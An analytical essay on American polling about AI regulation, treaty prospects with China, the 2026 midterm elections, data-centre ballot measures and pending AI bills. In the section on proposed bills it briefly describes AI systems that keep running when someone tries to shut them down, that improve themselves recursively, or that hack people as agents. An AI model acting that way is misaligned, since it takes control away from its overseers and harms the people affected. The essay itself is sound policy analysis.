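Support for domestic rules is even broader than worry about AI. In a Fox News poll, 77 percent of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Gallup found that 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans and independents wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security, though it did not ask which rules. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Congress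 could give most of these people what they asked for by passing a law that required nothing of other countries.

### One ban, with 63 percent support or 21 percent

Wording can change these majorities a great deal. Some of the best evidence comes from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious approach to AI. On 10 and 11 June 2026, the institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels and made them choose between policies presented in pairs.

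| Voters chose between | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% to 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 20% |

When the alternative was no regulation, 63 percent of voters supported a ban on companies building AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved such systems safe. Support was 21 percent when the alternative was mandatory standards, which would make companies guard against extreme risks, such as someone using AI to create a biological weapon.

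The 21 percent figure is a better guide to what voters would ask negotiators to seek. But as Putnam pointed out, a senator voting on a finished treaty has to choose between that treaty and no agreement. If no agreement meant no rules at all, the 63 percent figure would be a better guide to what the public would accept. Passing strong domestic standards first could make a treaty harder to sell, because rejecting it would look less dangerous and support for an international ban might well fall.

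The institute found a similar effect with data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Fifty-seven percent preferred a ban when the alternative was a local data centre with no AI rules, but support for the same ban fell to 38 percent when the alternative was a data centre with safety rules.

Questions that ask whether people agree with a single statement tend to produce higher figures. In the institute's survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, especially on a subject they have not thought about, and this one mentioned no downsides or alternative policies. The 82 percent and the 21 percent came from the same voters over the same two days. Voters could consistently give both answers, because proof of control is also a kind of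 safety standard. But an advocate who quoted only the higher figure would mislead people about how many voters wanted a ban.

The same caution applies to polls about superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports that 63 percent agreed that regulation should aim to prevent it, 16 percent disagreed and 21 percent did not know. In one place the article describes the goal as "delaying" superintelligence, and in another as preventing it. These are very different policies, and the drafters of a treaty would have to choose between them.

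Similarly, the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* found that 64 percent of 2,000 American adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe. The institute is also an advocacy group. Quinnipiac instead offered four choices, and only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated. Another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. According to El Balad's Arabic-language news report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 14 percent wanted to keep the current pace and 5 percent wanted to go faster. The two surveys reached different people, so it is unclear exactly how much of the difference came from the wording. But many people who would prefer a slowdown will presumably support a pause if a slowdown isn't one of the choices.

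Advocacy groups choose which questions to ask and which answers to put in the headline, but that does not make their data wrong. The AI Policy Institute acknowledges that the size of the majority for oversight depends on the question, and published the full wording of its questions. Pollsters without an obvious stake in AI policy have also found large majorities for safety rules. A poll's sponsor matters more for claims about the exact size of a majority or about support for an unusually strict measure.

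### Staying ahead of China

According to El Balad, 81 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety ahead of leading the race to innovate, and 69 percent thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China on AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least half of them gave both answers, because the two figures add up to 150 percent. People can consistently want to compete and think that safety matters more.

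Polls differ widely on how much Americans care about leading in AI. Gallup found that 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), and only 43 percent called it extremely or very important for the country to be the world leader in AI.

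Most of this gap probably comes from which answers the pollsters counted. Another 34 percent told Pew that leading was somewhat important, which brings the total to 77 percent, close to Gallup's figure. The Associated Press and NORC also counted only people who thought a goal extremely or very important. Slightly under half rated competing with China that highly, compared with about 80 percent for keeping AI under human control. Most Americans would like their country to lead, but fewer than half treat it as a high priority.

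Other pollsters have made people choose between caution and speed. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a survey of 1,001 registered voters from 12 to 15 December 2025, about 80 percent preferred careful development to manage risks to the country, while about 20 percent preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox News did not state any downside to careful development, so voters could choose it and still hope to stay ahead. The two answers also account for nearly all respondents, though it seems unlikely that so few were unsure.

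*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, conducted from 3 to 7 April 2026. Most preferred stricter AI regulation even when told that the United States might lose its lead.

*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a September 2026 Politico poll whose results were less favourable to a slowdown. Sixty-three percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were divided over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. President Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritise keeping the lead.

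Respondents could fear extinction and reject a slowdown without contradicting themselves. A unilateral slowdown protects people only if the rival follows, or if the country that slows down was the main source of danger. Someone who thinks China would build the same system with fewer precautions may conclude that falling behind makes a disaster more likely. People who fear AI can therefore support either a race or a limit, depending on what they expect China to do.

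Politicians who oppose restrictions can appeal to fear of China. America's New Majority Project, a political group, reported that more Americans thought Chinese leadership in AI would endanger their safety than thought rapid American development would. It advised that the threat of China could "soften support for restrictions". But only a minority in its poll favoured rapid development.

The preference for caution dates back to at least 2024. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reported an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,040 Americans in late June of that year, in which 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over being first with extremely powerful AI. The careful approach meant keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which probably made it more appealing to Republicans.

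CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it, but also wanted their country to develop AI faster than China. A unilateral slowdown would make it harder to have both. An agreement that slowed both countries might satisfy both wishes, which is a reasonable argument that a mutual limit would be more popular than an American one. But a limit that kept China permanently in second place would be very hard to negotiate.

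Many Americans may not think of their country as the leading power in AI. In the Pew Research Center survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, 18 percent thought they were about equal, and 33 percent were not sure. Voters who believe China is ahead might welcome a treaty limit because it would restrain the stronger side, or they might accept Reagan's argument against the nuclear freeze, that a halt would lock in the other side's advantage. An official campaigning for a treaty would have to explain which country was ahead before explaining why it was a good time to stop.

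Views on the importance of American leadership also differ by party and age. Pew found that 54 percent of Republicans considered it extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. The figure was 56 percent among people aged 65 and over and 26 percent among those under 30.

### Support for a weapons treaty

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland has tested opinion on an AI treaty more carefully. Its researchers give people a briefing and arguments for and against a proposal before asking them to decide. Experts on each side of the debate check that the briefing is balanced and that the arguments are the strongest available. The program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 1,202 adults from 30 July to 7 August 2025.

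One proposal was a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control. The UN secretary-general had called for a ban, but the American government opposed one and was developing such weapons itself. Between 60 and 64 percent of respondents found the arguments against the treaty convincing. These included the claims that the weapons could reduce civilian casualties and that a ban could give an advantage to enemies who used them anyway. Between 74 and 81 percent found the arguments in favour convincing, including the claim that the weapons might get out of control.

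In the end, 74 percent wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning the development of these weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Republicans (75 percent) and Democrats (77 percent) hardly differed. Among the quarter of respondents who lived in the most Republican states, 71 percent were in favour.

Support for the nuclear freeze was lower in ballot measures, after voters had heard a campaign against it, than in polls. The Maryland respondents had also heard opposing arguments, so their support should be less fragile than support measured by a simple yes-or-no question. But they had not been through months of advertising or heard a president of their own party tell them to oppose a particular treaty.

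Support for the weapons treaty had also fallen seven points since the program's survey of March 2024, when 81 percent favoured it. The drop is larger than the 2025 survey's margin of error, so opinion may really have shifted, though the survey did not establish why. Over the same period, support for testing AI programs that make important decisions about people's lives fell only from 81 to 79 percent.

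People may also see autonomous weapons as a special case. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, analysed a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Britain and the United States. Respondents judged six military uses of AI that differed in whether they involved lethal force and how autonomous they were. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, and people were considerably more tolerant of the other uses. The large majority for the Maryland treaty is therefore weak evidence that people would support a treaty restricting military AI in general.

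Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw greater risks in AI were more willing to let the military use it, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that some people treat a dangerous technology as a strategic necessity, which would help explain why alarm about AI does not always lead to support for limits.

### Allies, international bodies and China

The treaty question described a specific prohibition, and pollsters have found less support for broader cooperation. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 55 percent favoured coordinating AI standards with allies and 26 percent were against it. Among Republicans, 49 percent favoured coordination, while 72 percent supported controls on exports of AI software and hardware to adversaries.

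Export controls are meant to keep technology from a rival, whereas a mutual limit requires an agreement with that rival. The coordination question was only about allies. If barely half of voters support coordinating with friendly countries, it would be rash to assume that more would support the same arrangement with China. But voters may see less point in coordinating with allies than with a country they are racing.

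In the institute's 2024 survey, as TIME describes it, 50 percent of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing requirements. Another 23 percent preferred building powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. The result shows some support for worldwide limits. But under the more popular option the United States would enforce those limits, and a treaty would have to give China some say as well.

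Americans are less sure whom they would trust to run an international arrangement. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, a paper for a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025. They asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The choices were:

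- the US government;
- a foreign government;
- private firms;
- a public-private partnership;
- a multinational partnership;
- no oversight necessary;
- none of the above.

"None of the above" was the most common single answer. More than half of the people who chose something else picked one of the two kinds of partnership. Sargent and colleagues conclude that many Americans trust international bodies as overseers, even though 72 percent of the same sample rated American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a ten-point scale.

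That conclusion goes somewhat beyond what the question measured. Operating an AI system is different from inspecting one or enforcing a limit on it. A "multinational partnership" could mean a group of allied governments, a body that included China, or a group of companies. The paper treats "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some people who chose it may have distrusted everyone on the list. A public-private partnership also need not involve another country, so the combined total for the two kinds of partnership is weak evidence of support for an international body.

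The paper also used a statistical model to test how people's attitudes related to their choices, comparing each answer with "none of the above" and holding age, sex, income and other attitudes constant. For each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership, the odds of choosing the US government were about 14 percent higher and the odds of choosing private firms about 11 percent higher. That concern had no clear relationship with choosing a multinational partnership, but the odds of choosing one were about 23 percent higher for each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring AI.

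These correlations don't prove that a campaign could move opinion in the same way, but they suggest that warnings about AI and warnings about China could draw people towards different institutions. A president who constantly warned about China to win funding for American AI might make it harder to build support for an international body later.

### Opinion in Britain, China and five other countries

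The publics of two rival powers may want different things. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between invented proposals whose features vary randomly and independently, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice.

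Each participant compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people from harm or to promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules applied nationally or internationally.

People cared most about a proposal's aim. Across all seven countries, they chose proposals for safety about 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation, or roughly 56 percent to 44 percent in a choice between two options. They preferred international to national rules by only about a quarter as much, roughly 51.5 percent to 48.5 percent, though this preference was stronger for military AI.

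The average hides differences between countries. People in Britain, Brazil, Germany, India and South Africa preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. The two countries whose publics did not favour international regulation were also those with the most to give up. Lundgren and Tallberg note that opinion on trade and the environment also tends to reflect a country's competitive position.

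That explanation fits the theory that a leading power is especially hard to persuade, but seven countries are too few to test it. Americans also argued about giving up sovereignty long before AI, including over the League of Nations. People in China may be wary of telling a survey company that they want something other than national control. The theory explains the British result more easily, because Britain is not one of the two dominant AI powers and has more to gain from rules that restrain them.

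General support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. However, the Chinese preference for safety over innovation was weak enough that it could have been due to chance. Many Chinese people seem to want their own government to regulate AI.

The American result is not evidence of opposition to a treaty, because a respondent who slightly preferred national rules could still support international ones. Across all seven countries, even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of the rating scale. The experiment also described the level of regulation in only a few words, without saying whether China would take part, who would inspect whom or what would happen to a country that broke the rules.

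### Would support survive doubts about the rival?

Opponents of a binding limit would almost certainly argue that China would cheat. The Maryland survey gives some reason to think that many supporters could tolerate that doubt. At least 60 percent of its respondents found convincing the argument that a ban could give enemies the upper hand, yet no more than 26 percent declined to support the treaty. So at least 34 percent of respondents, more than half of those who found the argument convincing, supported the treaty anyway.

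This is encouraging for supporters of a treaty, but the test was mild. People can find an argument convincing without believing that the enemy will cheat. The proposal also included an international agency to enforce the ban, and respondents may have assumed that the agency would work. Many might have changed their minds if told that it could not inspect Chinese laboratories. The researchers did not vary the agency's powers or tell some respondents that a rival had refused to sign.

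The polls about slowing down alone are a harder test in one respect, because the United States would be acting without any promise from China. Someone who would accept stricter American rules even if it meant losing the lead should be willing to accept a treaty that China might keep only partly. By that reasoning, the majority that Change Research found suggests the public would support a treaty, though the division that Politico found makes that less certain. But these questions were about losing a race in general, not about China signing an agreement and then secretly breaking it.

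People may react more strongly to a broken promise than to a risk they accepted in advance. In the Arctic experiment by Mattes and Weeks, respondents punished presidents whose restraint China exploited. The experiment didn't involve a treaty, so it can't show how voters would respond to a treaty violation. But it suggests that support measured before an agreement could drop quickly afterwards, and senators would have to consider both the initial support and the possible drop.

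Support for a weapons ban may also depend on people's reasons for wanting it. Jungherr and colleagues cite earlier research that found some people oppose lethal autonomous weapons out of moral conviction and others because of the results they expect. If China secretly fielded effective autonomous weapons, people with a moral objection would have little reason to change their minds, but the others might decide that the United States needed the same weapons.

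A better survey would describe the same treaty to everybody and vary only the chance of catching a violation. Some respondents might read that inspectors would probably detect a large secret AI project within months, while others might read that inspectors would probably miss it. The difference in support between the two groups would show how much the public's approval depends on verification. It would also help show whether negotiators could win more votes at home by accepting a weaker limit with better inspections.

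## Does opinion on AI decide elections or move Congress?

On 3 November 2026 Americans elected a new House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, and Democrats won both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give them at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Many of the winners had campaigned against AI companies or data centres, and several said voters had given them a mandate to regulate. That claim depends on how much AI influenced voters, and pollsters reached very different answers.

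### Fifty-six percent and 1 percent

In an NBC News exit poll, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, reported at an event that AI was "the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote", according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

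NBC's 56 percent and Cygnal's 1 percent can both be right. NBC's respondents seem to have judged AI separately from other issues, so the same person could call AI, petrol prices and the war with Iran all major factors, while Cygnal's respondents seem to have chosen among issues. Someone who ranked AI fifth could easily be counted in NBC's figure but would not be in Cygnal's.

Neither poll shows how many people would switch sides over AI. The 56 percent includes many who would have voted the same way anyway, and the 1 percent leaves out anyone for whom AI was a secondary issue but still changed their vote. Even 1 percent could matter in a close race, because each voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. But most people who care that much about an issue have probably already picked a party.

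CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans in its exit poll opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

Voters who wanted to punish someone over AI had no obvious party to turn to. In an October poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 67 percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party had an advantage on it. Democrats did better on the narrower subject of data centres, where they led by 21 points among voters in battleground races, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The poll was released by Climate Power, an advocacy group that wanted Democrats to campaign on the issue, so the exact margin deserves some caution.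 Still, a party could plausibly win trust more easily on electricity bills and building permits than on a technology few voters understand.

### Data centres on the ballot

A data centre is the only part of the AI industry that many people will ever see. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 percent opposed building one in their community. Opposition was 76 percent among Democrats, 67 percent among independents and 52 percent among Republicans. In the NBC exit poll, 76 percent of voters were opposed.

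Forty-one local measures on data centres were on the ballot on 3 November, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for large projects. About half of the measures were in Ohio. Two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, banned data centres with 76 and 77 percent of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

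These places were not a random sample, because a measure usually reaches the ballot when local people are already angry or a developer has proposed a project. But the opposition crossed party lines. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the same event as Buchanan, saw little difference in how Democratic and Republican areas voted on restrictions.

The votes also had more force than the nuclear freeze referendums of 1982, because a city's ban on data centres is a legal limit within its boundaries. Kansas voters adopted one of the toughest bans, which lasts ten years and applies to data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). That headline exaggerates, because the measures were local and only about six of them were bans.

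Developers can avoid most of the other measures. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) says that many apply only to projects above a certain size, typically 25 megawatts of electrical demand, or only for a period such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. Existing data centres may become more valuable, since it will be harder for new ones to compete.

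Much of this opposition may also have little to do with AI. Asked for their reasons in the August survey, 28 percent of opponents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of utilities. Only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or the industry. A company could address most of the other complaints by paying for its own power, using less water or building somewhere else, as Nixon did when he moved missile-defence sites away from the suburbs.

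People may not name all their reasons for opposing data centres, though. Someone who raises water use at a council meeting might worry less about it if the building were a brewery. CBS News found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless". When he explained that data centres ran things like satellite navigation and Netflix, some replied that those already worked fine.

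### Did AI change who won?

The best case that opinion on AI decided an election comes from Ohio, where the Democrat Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted. Brown called Husted "the face of data centers" and blamed him for tax breaks that had attracted them. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had warned earlier in the year that data centres were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck". The committee had little reason to exaggerate its own candidate's weakness, unless it was trying to raise money.

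Governor Greg Abbott said in 2025 that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for data centres. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, dismissed this as a halt in name only, promised a moratorium on construction, and won the election. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs an AI safety group, thought Abbott might have done better if he had changed his position sooner, but found it hard to say he would have won.

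But Democrats did well almost everywhere that night. They won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since the Great Depression, and another in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by nearly 18 points. Prothom Alo's *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses* attributes the result mainly to high prices, the Iran war and anger at Trump. CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026) mentions the war and fuel prices, but not AI, in explaining why Alaska elected a Democrat. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology policy group, called attempts to describe this as an AI election "wish-casting". His group is friendly to the industry, but this coverage gives his view some support.

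In the August survey, 48 percent of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25 percent for the Republican. The link between opposing data centres and voting Democratic remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic differences. But some voters may have turned against data centres because they had already turned against Trump, who defended data centres loudly and at one point said that only people who wanted to live in squalor should refuse them.

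The issue of data centres probably helped Brown and Hinojosa, but it did not decide who controls Congress. Democrats gained nine Senate seats and needed four for a majority, so even if AI had decided five of those races, which nobody has shown, the other four would have given the party the Senate.

Politicians may change position without firm proof that opinion on AI decides elections. Abbott reversed his position on data centres months before the election, as did several other Republicans. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, also grew more sceptical of data centres and won re-election. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser, took these shifts as a sign of strong resistance, though he said he had not seen either governor's private polls.

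### What the money bought

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules, and its backers included the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wanted stricter rules and received money from the AI company Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which was published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

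| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future's better record mostly reflects its choice of candidates, many of whom were in safe seats and had said little about AI. It did badly where the outcome was in doubt. Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, lost in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*) after committees in or close to the network spent $4.8 million on her (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

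Leading the Future's most famous success came in June, in a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. It spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, and he lost. His defeat looked like a warning to any legislator thinking of writing a similar law. But Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so spending alone doesn't explain the result.

The victory also cost the network future donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned gift of another $25 million, and in October the network's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again. By then the networks were avoiding the voters they had hoped to influence. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis of federal records by The Intercept, which found that the two networks had put $50.7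 million into primaries and then largely stopped spending. Only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

Leading the Future also could not rely on the candidates it helped. It spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida after publicly supporting state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. The winning candidates backed by Public First included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had written major state AI laws. They will bring knowledge of the subject to the House, but they will be only two of its 435 members.

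Industry money may still be effective in Washington, where donors have an easier task. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". A group that wants no law needs only 41 senators to block one, and a few well-placed senators are usually enough to weaken or delay a bill.

### Blocking a ban on state laws

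The Senate held its most lopsided vote on AI well before the election. On 1 July 2025, it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Technology companies had wanted Congress to preempt, or override, state laws so that they would not have to follow 50 different sets of rules.

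The vote showed that the industry could lose badly in Congress, but it did not limit AI. A senator could vote to leave the matter to the states without wanting any state to pass a law.

Trump then tried to get part of the same result on his own. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge state AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws. None of these attempts had become a statute by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

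States meanwhile moved in both directions. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though an industry group asked him to veto it. Colorado weakened its 2024 AI Act after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill that would have made AI companies publish safety plans and report incidents, but he intends to bring it back.

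The elections should give supporters of state AI laws more chances to pass them. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. But a state can regulate only companies that operate there, and it cannot make an agreement with China. Strict laws in enough large states could slow American AI development without restraining China's.

### The FRONTIER Act

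Legislators had introduced dozens of AI bills by September. Of those with support from both parties, the FRONTIER Act attracted the most attention. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. They had circulated a draft in June that would have overridden certain state laws for three years, and a safety group immediately objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

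The bill would cover only developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, an enormous amount of computing. They would have to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety. The bill also includes an emergency power that is much closer to a limit. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the secretary of commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

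That would be a considerable legal power, but its use would depend on the secretary. A secretary appointed by a president who opposes slowing down would presumably use it only after something had gone very wrong.

In exchange for these duties, the July version barred states from imposing new ones of the same kind. After the election Trahan proposed reversing this, so that the federal law would set a minimum and stronger state laws would stay in force. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, she also wanted companies to disclose recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, and to submit to audits of it. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

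This is probably the most direct effect of the election on AI legislation so far. The July version of the bill gave Republicans a reason to vote for it, because the industry got one set of rules in return for accepting some regulation. The stricter version pleases more Democrats but removes that reason. Supporters of the freeze resolution had the opposite problem in 1983, when they gained votes by adding exceptions until little of the resolution was left.

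### Trump and the companies

Fortune reports that Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. His administration has preferred promises from AI companies. On 29 September he and six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House that the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company to oversee safety, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

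A company might keep such a promise to protect its reputation, or because it expects Congress to pass something harsher if it doesn't. It can also drop the promise when a competitor pulls ahead. The accord appealed to Trump because it let him show worried voters that he was acting, without giving up any of the country's lead. A proposal for arms talks once appealed to Reagan for the same reason.

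Some of the pressure he faces comes from AI companies, several of whose leaders have called for development to slow so that regulation can catch up. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Neither company can bring about global cooperation without governments.

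### Who is asking for a halt, and where

The strictest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in September. It would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the government sets up an agency to protect the public.

The bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, including speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems and continuing to run when someone tries to shut it down. A system could do some of these things long before it outperformed people at nearly everything. If a system had to meet only some of the criteria, the ban could apply much earlier than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

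Other Democrats have taken similar positions. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, wants to ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit self-improving models until certain safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. William Lawrence, a new member of the House from Michigan, campaigned against a local data centre project and called for a pause on AI development.

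Representative Ted Lieu's milder proposal would require companies to be able to switch off their systems. Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican senator, and Chris Murphy, a liberal Democrat, have a bill that would let victims sue when AI agents hack them. Outside Congress, the Leadership Now Project, a business group, wants mandatory incident reports and government power to stop the release of catastrophically dangerous models.

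| Proposal | What it would limit | Does another country have to agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Release of superintelligence; advanced development until an agency exists | No |
| Khanna's planned bill | Self-improving models until safeguards exist | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Particular models, if the commerce secretary issues an emergency order | No |
| Lieu's bill | Systems that a company cannot shut down | No |
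| Amodei's essay | The pace of frontier development | Yes, for its third step |

Almost all of this demand is for American law. Today's strictest bills take the unilateral approach that Randall Forsberg persuaded nuclear activists to abandon. The Sanders–Casar pause, for example, would end once the United States had a new agency, regardless of what China was doing.

The United States has good reason to begin at home, because it could hardly ask China to accept inspections of Chinese AI companies without inspecting its own. But Trump's warning about China is strongest against a unilateral pause. Supporters have to persuade senators that a pause is worthwhile even if China does not pause, or explain how it would lead to an agreement.

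Street protest over AI also looks much smaller than the freeze campaign was at its height. A photograph with Fortune's October article shows a small group holding signs before a hearing on AI safety at City Hall in New York, the city where the freeze campaign held its largest rally. One photograph can't show the size of a movement, and people now have other ways to organise. Still, much of the visible activism in 2026 aimed to stop the construction of buildings, and people who succeeded in that have not necessarily joined a campaign for anything else.

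### Is pressure turning into binding law?

Those who think public opinion on AI decides elections or moves Congress can point to several changes in a short time. The AI industry lost 99 to 1 in the Senate, and its largest political network then pulled back from contested races because the public disliked AI. Republican governors changed their positions. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to write bills and investigate AI malfunctions. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Joe Biden, thinks members of Congress now fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money.

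Sceptics can point out that, as of early December, Congress had enacted none of the bills that would limit how companies develop AI, and the White House had only an unenforceable accord. Even the new House majority was struggling to agree on how to organise its work on AI. The incoming speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, had not ruled out a special House panel on the subject, but some Democrats who expected to chair committees were lobbying against it to protect their own authority. On 1 December Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as leader instead of choosing Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI.

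The outgoing Senate did act quickly on one AI-related bill. On 9 November, six days after the election, it voted 73 to 25 to take up the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The bill would change how federal agencies grant permits and would direct regulators to protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. It addresses a complaint voters had been making, but would not regulate the AI systems that run in those data centres.

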